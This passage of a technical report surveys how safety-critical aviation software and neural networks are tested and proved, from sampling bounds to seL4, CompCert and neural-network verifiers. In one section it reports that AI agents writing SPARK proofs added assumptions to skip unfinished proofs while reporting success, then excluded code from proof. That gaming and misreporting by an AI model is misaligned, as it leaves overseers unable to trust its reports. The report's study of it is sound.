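A network the size of the single large ACAS Xu copy has 600,000 weights of 32 bits each, so N is 2 to the power 19.2 million. If it trained on 120 million random encounters, as many as there are points in the 2018 table, the bound would be 0.235 for any reasonable δ. Even if the network made no mistakes in training, the formula would allow an error rate of up to 23.5% on new encounters. Reducing the margin to one percentage point would take about 67 billion examples.

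More elaborate bounds are tighter. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy trained a randomised network to sort handwritten digits into two groups and proved an upper limit of about 16% on its error rate. Its measured test error was about 3%. The result was a notable advance, because most earlier bounds for networks of that size exceeded 100%, but 16% is still far too high for a safety-critical system.

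A separate test set gives a much tighter result, because the network is already fixed and N is 1. Pai uses a two-sided version of the formula, known as Hoeffding's inequality, to calculate that 26,393 independent samples are enough to leave at most a one-in-1,000 chance that the measured error differs from the true error by more than 1.2 percentage points.

All these results limit the average error but not the worst case. Suppose a detector misses at most one pedestrian in 1,000, and one pedestrian in 2,000 uses a wheelchair. The detector could miss every wheelchair user and still make only half the errors that limit allows. If it were then used outside a hospital, where more pedestrians use wheelchairs, its average error would rise sharply even though the network had not changed.

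### From a safety target to a miss rate

Pai mainly wanted to work out how well a network must perform to meet the aircraft's needs. His example is a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "no entry" sign. Under the safety assessment, it may miss a sign in at most two of every 10,000 taxi operations. As the aircraft approaches the sign, the network examines 12 images, and ordinary code confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six.

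The system therefore misses the sign only if the network misses it in seven or more images. If the misses are independent and each has probability q, the chance of that is

Σ C(12, i) · qⁱ · (1 − q)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12.

This meets the target for q up to about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1. When q is 0.1, the network misses one image in ten and the system misses one sign in 20,000.

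The calculation assumes independence, but Pai acknowledges that consecutive images of the same sign are not independent. He argues that the assumption is acceptable for setting the requirement, provided that nobody uses it to verify the finished system. This distinction is risky. Suppose the network always recognises nine signs in ten and never recognises the tenth, perhaps because it is faded. The network still misses one image in ten, but the system misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the permitted rate.

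Pai keeps the original limit on missed signs as a separate requirement, so a proper test would catch this. By the 3/n rule, about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign would support the limit. An airport trial of that size is conceivable. Direct testing can work here because the pilot remains the main safeguard and the assessment classes a malfunction of the alert as minor.

### Finding rare failures with fewer trials

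Testers can save effort through importance sampling, which means choosing inputs that are likely to cause failures and then correcting for that choice. If an input x occurs with probability Pr(x) in operation and q(x) in the test, a failure on x is weighted by Pr(x) ÷ q(x).

Suppose a vehicle fails in one of every 100 encounters with a flooded underpass at night, and such encounters make up one in 10,000 of the situations it meets. It then fails this way in one of every million situations. A tester who samples only these encounters would see about 100 failures in 10,000 trials, while ordinary sampling would take about 100 million trials to find as many. But the tester has to think of flooded underpasses in advance, and has to know how common these encounters are to work out the overall rate. If the vehicle also fails in low winter sun, this test would miss those failures. Salako and Muhammad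 note that such methods typically need fully specified prior beliefs, detailed data or validated simulation models.

Adaptive stress testing automates more of the search. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test a prototype of ACAS X in simulation. A simulated encounter normally uses random numbers for things like pilots' responses and aircraft movements. In a stress test, a search algorithm chooses those numbers. It receives a reward if the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, and a penalty for each improbable event in the encounter. Over many runs, it learns to find near-collisions that could plausibly happen.

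The search gives engineers specific failures to study, and a later version of the method looks for cases where a new system fails and an older one does not. It does not give the total probability of failure, because the system may fail in many other ways that the search never reached. Finding no failures is also weak evidence that none exist, unless separate evidence shows that the search would have found one.

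In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton used related methods to estimate how often random inputs would make small language models choose a particular word fragment. They found the true probabilities, which ranged from about one in 100,000 to one in a billion, by running each model about 4 billion times. Importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolating from the model's internal activations, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

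*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Erik Jones and colleagues, extrapolates from the worst queries in a test. The team estimated each query's probability of producing a harmful response, and found that the highest probability in a batch grew predictably with batch size. Their forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many queries as the team had tested. In aviation, a thousandfold reduction in testing would cut 3 billion hours to 3 million. But somebody would have to show that the trend continues at the very low failure rates required in aviation, and Butler and Finelli had already warned that a reliability model's accuracy at moderate failure rates is little reason to trust it at extremely low ones.

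### A proposed certificate for black boxes

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a certificate for high-risk AI systems that requires no access to a model's weights. A public authority would set an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the model must withstand, such as glare or scratches on a lens. The developer would then show by sampling that the model's failure probability stays within the limit.

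For each test image, a tool called RoMA generates many slightly altered copies and records the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy. If those scores follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed to fit one, RoMA uses the distribution to calculate how often confidence in a wrong answer would exceed a chosen threshold. A companion tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many images and adds an error margin based on Hoeffding's inequality.

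In earlier work on the small ACAS Xu networks, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of an exact count and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. That is accurate enough to be useful for comparing two versions of a network. But Levy and Perl's example is a braking system with a target of one failure in a billion hours, and an error of one percentage point is ten million times larger than one in a billion.

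On a normal curve, a one-in-a-billion outcome lies about six standard deviations from the centre. A few thousand samples can show that the curve fits near the middle, but they give almost no information about whether it fits that far out.

Hoeffding's inequality requires far more samples than the 3/n rule. Levy and Perl say that developers can use the inequality to calculate the required sample size in advance, but they do not give the figure for their own target. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, it is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, which would take about 73,000 years to test at a million images a second. The 3/n rule, adjusted to 99% confidence, requires 4.6 billion trials without a failure. The braking example includes no measured results.

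gRoMA also starts only from images that the model already classifies correctly. Its score therefore leaves out the pedestrians whom the model misses without any glare or scratches. Levy and Perl acknowledge other limits, including that sampling can overlook a narrow region of catastrophic errors and so certify an unsafe system. Their stronger idea is the first stage, in which an authority has to publish the failure rate it will accept before anyone runs a test.

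## Proofs about programs, and the bugs found in proved programs

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input to a program at once, which testing cannot do. A program is called proved when a computer has checked a proof that its code meets its specification for every input the proof covers. Engineers call this formal verification.

### One input in four billion

A function that computes the absolute value of a number x shows how such a proof works:

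if x < 0 then y = −x, otherwise y = x.

Its specification is a contract with two parts. The precondition is what must be true before the code runs, here only that x is a signed 32-bit integer. The postcondition is what must be true afterwards, here that y is not negative and equals either x or −x.

A proof tool works backwards from the postcondition. If x is zero or more, then y = x and the postcondition holds. If x is negative, then y = −x, and the computer must be able to store that number. The largest signed 32-bit integer is 2,147,483,647, so x must be at least −2,147,483,647. But x can be one lower, −2,147,483,648, and the proof fails for that value alone. On most processors, negating it gives the same negative number.

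A million random tests would have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of including that input. Once the proof attempt has exposed it, the programmer can change the code or tighten the precondition to exclude it. If the precondition is tightened, the programmer must also prove that any code calling the function never passes it that value. When the input comes from outside the program, there is no calling code to check, so the precondition becomes an assumption about a sensor or a pilot.

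Loops are harder to verify because a tool cannot check every possible number of passes. Someone has to find an invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and stays true after each one. In large proofs, finding and proving invariants has taken most of the effort.

Abstract interpretation needs less human work. It looks for faults that no program should have, such as overflow or division by zero, by running the code on ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose A and B are airspeed readings from 0 to 300 knots, and a program stores 50 × (A + B) in a 16-bit integer, which can hold at most 32,767. The sum lies between 0 and 600 and the result between 0 and 30,000, so two steps of arithmetic rule out overflow for all 90,601 pairs of whole-number readings.

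The drawback is false alarms. If the program instead computes w × A + (100 − w) × B, with a weight w from 0 to 100, each product can reach 30,000, and a simple tool will warn that the sum could reach 60,000. The sum can't exceed 30,000, because the two weights always add up to 100. Tool builders reduce such warnings by tailoring the analysis to one family of programs. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues report in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* that a tool called Astrée gives almost no false alarms on Airbus control programs of the kind it was built for, and can analyse 500,000 lines of code.

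### Proof as certification evidence

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers replace some tests with formal verification. Structural coverage doesn't apply to a proof, because a proof doesn't run the code. According to Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, developers instead show that they have proved each requirement and justified every assumption, that the requirements define an output for every input condition, and that data flows only where the design intended. They also review the code for parts that don't correspond to any requirement.

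Airbus began using proof in this way in 2002, before the supplement existed, and had to get the certification authorities to accept it as an alternative to the standard. In its "unit proof", engineers write the low-level requirements of each C function as logical formulas, and a tool tries to prove that the function meets them. Unit proof has replaced some of the testing for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. Airbus still tests the high-level requirements, which are in ordinary language, and analyses the compiler's output, because the proofs cover the source code and not the machine code that runs on the aircraft.

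Dassault Aviation tried formal verification on flight-control software for its Falcon business jets to show that abnormal inputs could not push internal values out of range. Abstract interpretation proved about 85% of a few hundred such conditions, and deductive proof handled the rest. The analysis took about a person-month to set up and saved about a person-month on every software release.

Both companies valued the savings, especially on repeated checks after a change. The safety gain is less clear. Moy and Ledinot, writing with colleagues from Airbus and elsewhere, said that no deaths had been attributed to faulty implementation of software requirements since the previous version of the standard appeared in 1992. They added that errors in software already in service tend to be in the requirements. A proof that code meets its low-level requirements removes faults that were already rare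 in aircraft, but not the more common errors in the requirements themselves.

### seL4 and CompCert

An operating-system kernel controls the processor and memory for every other program, so a fault in it can damage anything else on the computer. seL4 is a small kernel whose developers proved in 2009 that its C code does only what an abstract specification allows. The kernel therefore never crashes or enters an endless loop, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

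Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, reports 7,500 lines of verified C and 200,000 lines of proof. Design, coding and proof together took about 25 person-years, including research and new tools. Student projects and work on a second version had exposed 16 defects in the C code before its proof began in earnest. The proof exposed another 144, many of them simple slips that could crash the kernel or make it insecure. This was not a comparison with a full test campaign, but it shows how many ordinary mistakes can remain in code that people are already using.

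Changes were expensive too. One new feature affected less than 5% of the code, but repairing the proof took about a person-year.

The first proof assumed that the compiler was correct. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, removed that assumption by proving that the compiled binary matches the C code. They also proved that the kernel enforces its access rules. They still assumed that the handwritten assembly code, start-up code, cache management and hardware were correct. Airbus suspected that radiation had caused a hardware error in an A320 that pitched down in 2025.

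CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that, for any source program with a defined meaning, the assembly code behaves as the source program prescribes if compilation succeeds. Xavier Leroy, its main developer, reported in 2009 that the development had 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq, about three-quarters of them proof, and had taken about three person-years. The theorem depends on mathematical models of C and of the processor's assembly language. At that time, it did not cover the first stage of reading the C code or the final stages that turn assembly code into a running program.

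### Trying to break proved programs

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert and ten other compilers. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that avoid behavior the language standard leaves undefined or unspecified, so each program has only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If one compiler's version gave a different output from the majority, that compiler probably had a bug.

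"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that found more than 325 bugs. Every compiler tested, including several routinely used for safety-critical devices, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. In these tests, no two unrelated compilers gave the same wrong answer, whereas Knight and Leveson's 27 program versions often failed on the same inputs.

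CompCert had six wrong-code bugs in its first stage, which nobody had proved correct. One made a program treat −1 as larger than 1. Two more bugs came from the model of PowerPC assembly language, which left out the limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The proof was valid, but the model it relied on did not quite match the real processor. The assembler, which runs next, rejected the oversized numbers.

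Csmith found bugs in the optimising stages of every other compiler tested, but none in those of CompCert, which its developers had proved correct. Partly in response to the study, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of the first stage. Yang and colleagues then ran tests for about six processor-years on the version under development and did not find a case where it generated wrong code.

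In a second study, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months reviewing and testing three research prototypes of distributed systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Such systems must keep copies of the same data consistent across several computers, even when messages are lost or machines crash. The team tested them with lost and duplicated network packets, disk errors and unusual requests, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others.

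They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects the proved code to the network and disk. Verdi's server, for example, crashed when a client's request arrived in two pieces, and Chapar's servers needed a reliable network but used a protocol that can lose or repeat packets. Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification allowed a system to carry out a repeated request twice. The other three bugs were in the verification tools, and two of those could make a tool accept an incorrect program.

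None of the 16 bugs was in the proved protocols, although the team searched specifically for protocol bugs and found that mature unproved systems have many. The study covered only three prototypes, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. But the CompCert results show the same pattern, and both studies suggest that testers of a proved program should concentrate on the code and assumptions its proof does not cover. Fonseca and colleagues built a test kit that does this, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

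The tools also need testing. In *Testing static analyzers with randomly generated programs*, Cuoq, Monate and colleagues tested Frama-C, the analysis platform that Dassault used for its Falcon software, with Csmith and found fifty bugs, some in the component that calculates ranges. A bug there could in principle hide a real overflow, which is why aviation authorities require evidence about a tool when its results replace a test.

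AI agents now do this kind of searching. A post on kirancodes.me describes a weekend test of lean-zip, a compression library written and proved in Lean, which is a programming language and proof assistant. The library's main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte gives back the original. A Claude agent ran the library 105 million times and found no memory errors in the proved code. It found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the unproved code that every compiled Lean program depends on, and an input that could make the library stop responding. According to an extract in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), both bugs were outside what the proofs covered. The main theorem applies only to files that the library itself has compressed, so it doesn't cover damaged files that someone else supplies.

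### What AI has done to the cost

Until recently, expert labour was the main obstacle to proving more software correct. Language-model agents have changed this quickly, and there are now results for complete systems.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that MIT developed for teaching. Their theorem covers the compiled binary running on a detailed model of a RISC-V processor, with several cores, interrupts and sudden power failures. It implies that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only that or one of a stated set of error messages. It does not guarantee that the system will print anything, since a kernel that never printed would also satisfy it. The proof exposed 11 bugs in xv6, one in the official processor model and one in a tool that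 translates the model.

*SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes a small JavaScript engine that AI agents wrote and proved under one researcher's guidance. The engine translates programs into machine code while they run, a process that has led to many serious security bugs in browsers. The proof shows that the compiled engine does not crash on any input, given models of the processor and Linux. It does not show that the engine does JavaScript arithmetic correctly.

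| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof per line of code | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | 7,500 | 200,000 | 27 | 25 person-years, with design and coding |
| xv6 (2026) | 6,657 | 1.6 million | 240 | 102 days |
| SafeJIT (2026) | 6,500 | 485,000 | 75 | four weeks, with coding |

The three projects proved different theorems, and the later ones could build on logical frameworks and processor models that did not exist in 2009. Even so, the MIT work took about seven person-months if both researchers worked full-time for all 102 days. The agents' proofs are much longer than the human ones, but this matters little because a computer checks them and nobody has to read them.

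*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) directly estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving in human supervision when agents write and verify software. The estimate rests on a single comparison, an encryption scheme for which the agents needed about six hours of human supervision and a junior developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work. In all, the agents wrote and verified about 75,900 lines of security software in SPARK, a language for high-integrity systems. Most of it was proved only to be free of run-time errors such as overflow, not to compute the right result.

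Real defects survived these proofs. In the same encryption scheme, a routine always packed two bits into each number, which is right for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. Published test values exposed this defect. In a program for secure remote login, the agent swapped two fields in the calculation of a key. The tool had proved everything it was required to prove, but nobody had listed the order of the fields as a property to prove. A trial with independently written software exposed the defect when the opening exchange worked but the first encrypted message failed.

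The agents also cheated. When one could not complete some proofs, it added statements that made the tool assume the missing facts, then reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp forbade the practice. The agent later excluded pieces of code from the proof. An automatic ban on exclusions was impractical because some code, such as network handling, has to stay outside the proof. A reviewer of AI-written proofs can therefore skip the proof steps but must check every assumption and exclusion.

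A bug in the proof checker itself is a more worrying target for an agent like that. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) presented a tiny invalid proof of the theorem, which Lean accepted. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Someone writing a proof in good faith is unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident, but an agent that is trying only to get its proof accepted might find one. A good defence is to run the proof through several independently written checkers. Lean (2026) hosts a public collection of these checkers so that disagreements between them will reveal bugs.

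The work needed to produce a proof has fallen more than the work needed to trust it, as *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) also observes. Someone still has to decide whether the theorem is the right one and whether the model matches the machine. In May 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) still described verified code as too expensive for most production use. Verification work is getting closer to aviation, though. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports that agents working with almost no human labour proved over 1,200 theorems about three existing codebases and found real bugs in a drone autopilot.

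### Using AI to write the component

If AI can write both a program and its proof, engineers could use a trained model to design a component instead of using the model itself as the component. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued for a broad version of this idea in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). People may be unable to understand a powerful AI system, but if it produces a program with a proof, they need to trust only the specification and a simple checker.

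*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out a general scheme with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification within the world model, or a limit on the probability that it does not. For collision avoidance, the world model would cover how aircraft move and how pilots respond, and the specification would set a minimum separation. The system can be a trained network, but a program designed for proof would be much easier to verify.

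Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs work on complete sets of symbolic rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set. Even if they did, he argues, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees about an AI system acting in the world.

The bugs in proved programs support him to some extent. Eleven of the 16 that Fonseca and colleagues found occurred where proved code interacted with a network or disk that did not behave as the code's developers had assumed. Networks and disks are human inventions with manuals, so a model of wet runways or pedestrians, which have none, is likely to contain more wrong assumptions.

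In the LessWrong discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro replied that engineers do not have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable. He also expected many safety applications to follow once AI reached the level of a human PhD in theorem proving, which he discussed as a prospect for 2026. The xv6 and SafeJIT proofs support much of this for software. However, another participant, who strongly favours shipping code with proofs attached, called the wider proposals wildly unrealistic.

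The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, takes a similar position. He welcomes using AI to write verified tools but does not see this as a substitute for work on AI safety, partly because developers who gave up generally capable AI for such tools would be uncompetitive. He also thinks that some proposed guarantees about biology would require roughly a thousand years of progress in the field.

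Much of the disagreement is about how much of the world the specification has to describe. A specification can leave out a lot and still be useful if its assumptions are cautious. For collision avoidance, engineers could assume that the other aircraft may turn as sharply as any aircraft of its type can, and prove that the system's advice prevents a collision for every path within that limit. They would need to know that no real aircraft exceeds the limit and that the sensors report the other aircraft's position to within a stated error, but they would not need to know the weather or the pilot's intentions.

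An AI agent could write a pedestrian detector in ordinary code and prove that it never crashes or overflows. It could not prove that the detector recognises every pedestrian, because nobody can write the postcondition, which would have to define exactly which inputs show a pedestrian.

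## Proofs about trained networks

A trained network is a fixed piece of arithmetic, even though engineers can't trace its weights to requirements. If someone can state a condition on its inputs and a condition on its outputs, a computer can try to prove that every input meeting the first gives an output meeting the second. Such a proof covers every input in the range, including those between test points, but it doesn't explain how the network works.

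### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two ReLU units and one input x, which can be anything from −1 to 1:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Suppose engineers need to know that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, the calculation with ranges that abstract interpretation also applies to programs. Each unit outputs a value between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the method allows both units to output 1 together, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once.

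Splitting the range at x = 0 solves the problem. If x is zero or more, the second unit outputs zero and y = x. If x is zero or less, the first unit outputs zero and y = −x. On each half, the network's output is a straight line whose highest value is 1, so the property holds for every x in the range.

A unit is undecided if its input could be positive or negative within the range. Each undecided unit doubles the number of possible cases, so n of them can produce 2ⁿ cases. The three-unit network in the first section, which wrongly gives "clear of conflict" for x between 0.45 and 0.55, has eight possible cases, but only four occur. Interval arithmetic shows only that its score lies between −21 and 19. Splitting the range at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 gives four pieces, on each of which the score is a straight line. Two of these pieces meet at x = 0.5, where the score is +1 and the network's answer is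 wrong. A failed proof can therefore give engineers an exact input that causes an error.

Katz and colleagues proved that checking such properties is NP-complete. Confirming a suspected violation is easy, because anyone can run the network on that input. Finding one can be as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to confirm, and nobody knows a fast general method for those. The proof builds logic out of ReLU units. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then

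1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 when all three are 0. That is the statement "a or b or c", and 1 − a is "not a". A network can add up the results of many such statements, and the total equals the number of statements only if all of them are true. A fast way to find out whether any ReLU network can reach a given output would therefore also be a fast way to solve any logic puzzle of this form. This result is about the worst case, and real networks can be much easier.

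### Ten properties of ACAS Xu

Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' tool, delays splitting units into their two cases. It treats each unit's input and output as separate variables and at first allows them to break the ReLU rule. It solves the linear equations between the layers, then repairs one at a time the units that break the rule. It splits a unit only after repairing it five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of each variable, and after splits on about 10% of the units, the narrower ranges often settled all the others.

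The team tried Reluplex on the 45 prototype ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLU units each. Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 units in a single layer. The team wrote ten properties that a sensible collision-avoidance system should have and searched for inputs that violated them. COC stands for "clear of conflict", and in these networks the recommended advisory is the one with the lowest score.

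| Property | Networks | Held | Failed | Unfinished | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: COC score stays below a limit | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: COC never has the worst score | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder close ahead and approaching: not COC | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder close ahead, flying away more slowly: not COC | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
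| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: COC | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after weak left: COC or weak left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| 9. Intruder near, after weak right: strong left | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away: COC | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |

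Of the 171 checks, 130 properties held, 36 failed and five did not finish. The finished checks took about ten days of computing.

The failure of property 8 revealed a real error in the network. The property covers encounters in which the intruder is behind and to the right, the two aircraft are flying in nearly the same direction, and they have 100 seconds before they lose vertical separation. Reluplex found such an encounter in which the network chose neither of the permitted advisories and disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

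The 35 failures of property 2 turned out to be acceptable because the property was stricter than the system needed. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away. Boniol and colleagues later found that four of the ten properties fail on some of the lookup tables, so other properties on the list may also be too strict.

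A property that holds may also cover very few of the possible inputs. Property 3 applies only when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and the aircraft are closing at more than 1,900 feet per second, which leaves less than a second before they meet or pass. Its inputs make up about one part in 40 million of the full range of distances, angles and speeds. Such a small region may still be important, but proofs of properties 3 and 4 leave almost all encounters unexamined. Property 7 covered the full range for one network, but Reluplex could not finish checking it.

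### What the tools can do now

Later tools get tighter bounds by using sloping lines instead of fixed limits. In the two-unit network, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (1 + x) ÷ 2 for x between −1 and 1, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x) ÷ 2. Adding the two gives

y ≤ (1 + x) ÷ 2 + (1 − x) ÷ 2 = 1,

which is the exact limit, with no splitting at all. Larger networks still need splits, but fewer of them, and graphics processors can work through many cases at once.

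*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed in July 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, works in this way and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, including those that Reluplex had left unfinished. One of them, PyRAT, took less than three seconds for each of the first 45 proofs in the published results. Reluplex had needed an average of 2.7 hours per network for property 1. Faster hardware accounts for some of the difference.

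These are the winner's results on some of the other problem sets:

| Task | Fitted numbers per network | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Image recognition, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Object recognition with a moving camera | 466,000–7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
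| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image recognition, VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is about 10,000 times larger than an ACAS Xu network, but its verification problems concern small changes to one image, which can leave most of its units decided. The vision transformers are much smaller than VGG-16 but use functions that are harder to bound than ReLU. Levy and Perl argue that exact verification is intractable for networks of more than a few thousand units. The VGG-16 results show that this is too pessimistic for some properties, but it is closer to the truth for harder questions, such as what share of the inputs violates a property. The exact method for calculating that share, which Levy and Perl compared with their sampling tool, ran out of time after 24 hours on networks only slightly larger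 than ACAS Xu's.

The tools make mistakes too. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, in fourth place, gave 94. Vibecheck, in second place, gave none, although its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

For most problems the organisers do not know the right answer, so a false proof is detected only if another tool finds a counterexample. That check was weak for the vision-transformer problems because the set's designers had removed images for which they could find counterexamples. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 of these problems, while no other tool reported more than 123. ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the competition. One problem set contains deliberately hidden counterexamples to catch false proofs,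 and the organisers eventually want to require every tool to output a proof that others can check.

### A stable answer can be a wrong one

Most of the image problems in the competition concern robustness, meaning that small changes to an input do not alter the answer. Katz and colleagues tested this at five arbitrary inputs to one ACAS Xu network. Three advisories stayed the same throughout the largest neighbourhood tested around the input. The other two could change within half that size, but not within a quarter of it. For one input, widening the neighbourhood tenfold raised the running time from 6 seconds to more than four hours.

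A robustness proof doesn't show that the network's original answer was right. For example, a network that always outputs "clear of conflict" is perfectly robust. The competition's two vision transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, so some proofs about such networks could confirm that a wrong answer is stable.

"Certified accuracy" is a better measure because it counts only the images that a network classifies correctly and provably still would after any small change. One network in the competition, which sorts small pictures into ten classes, classified 83.5% of test images correctly. Its certified accuracy was 66.0% for changes of up to two brightness steps out of 255. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to eight steps, classified 57.2% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.5%.

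The changes are also much smaller than those that occur when a camera is in use. The moving-camera problems involve movements such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. An aircraft's vibration would move a camera further than that. For traffic signs, the winning tool found 36 counterexamples, and no tool proved any image robust.

Ideally a proof would cover every input, not just those near a few chosen ones. Katz and colleagues tried this by running two copies of a network side by side to check whether similar inputs could ever give very different scores. This doubles the number of units and removes the restriction to a small range of inputs, and they succeeded only on small networks.

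### From one advisory to a whole encounter

A collision-avoidance system gives an advisory every second, and a series of reasonable advisories can end in a collision. Suppose two aircraft are flying straight at each other, and one could avoid the collision by turning either left or right. If its network alternates between left and right, each advisory is acceptable on its own, but the aircraft continues almost straight ahead.

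To rule this out, engineers have to verify the network together with a model of how aircraft move. They start with a set of possible positions, use a verification tool to find every advisory the network could give there, calculate where the aircraft could be a second later, and repeat. Each calculated set is slightly too large, and the excess builds up, so the analysis can predict collisions that could never happen.

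Julian and Kochenderfer used this approach to prove two simplified systems safe, provided that the aircraft manoeuvred within stated limits. Relaxing those limits led to potentially unsafe encounters. Properties 3 and 4 had held for the early ACAS Xu networks in all 84 checks, but Bak and Tran found collisions when they studied whole encounters with these networks, even assuming perfect sensors, pilots who responded instantly and an intruder that flew straight.

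The model of motion can be a source of error. In one set of competition problems, the tools had to prove that a network keeps a small drone stable, and the two best tools solved all 80. But the designers had replaced the drone's equations of motion with another small network that approximates them. The proofs therefore apply only to the approximation, and someone would still have to show how far a real drone can depart from it.

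### Real numbers and computer numbers

Many verification tools reason about exact real numbers, but computers round the result of nearly every step. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits. In this format, working from left to right, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. A network adds up long lists of numbers in every layer, and different processors may add them in different orders.

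Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point rounding errors can invalidate a proof. For a trained network, they efficiently found inputs that contradicted a verifier's robustness claims. They also constructed networks that made a different type of verifier give wrong results. Because they searched for failures deliberately, their results don't establish how often rounding would cause one by accident. The failures still matter because a proof is supposed to cover the inputs that testing would not find by chance.

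Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected the error when it grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct result.

The competition changed its rules in 2026 because of the same problem. Its organisers used to accept counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small amount, so one tool could prove a property, another could find a counterexample to it, and both would be counted as correct. Now the input must meet its conditions exactly. If the output misses its conditions by up to 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its answer can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network.

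One remedy is to prove the slightly stronger property that the best score beats the others by more than the largest possible rounding error, since rounding then can't change the advisory. However, ReLU networks are continuous, so the two best scores must be equal somewhere on every boundary between two advisories, and no margin is possible there. PyRAT instead includes rounding errors in its own calculations when it runs on an ordinary processor.

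### Storing the answers the network gets wrong

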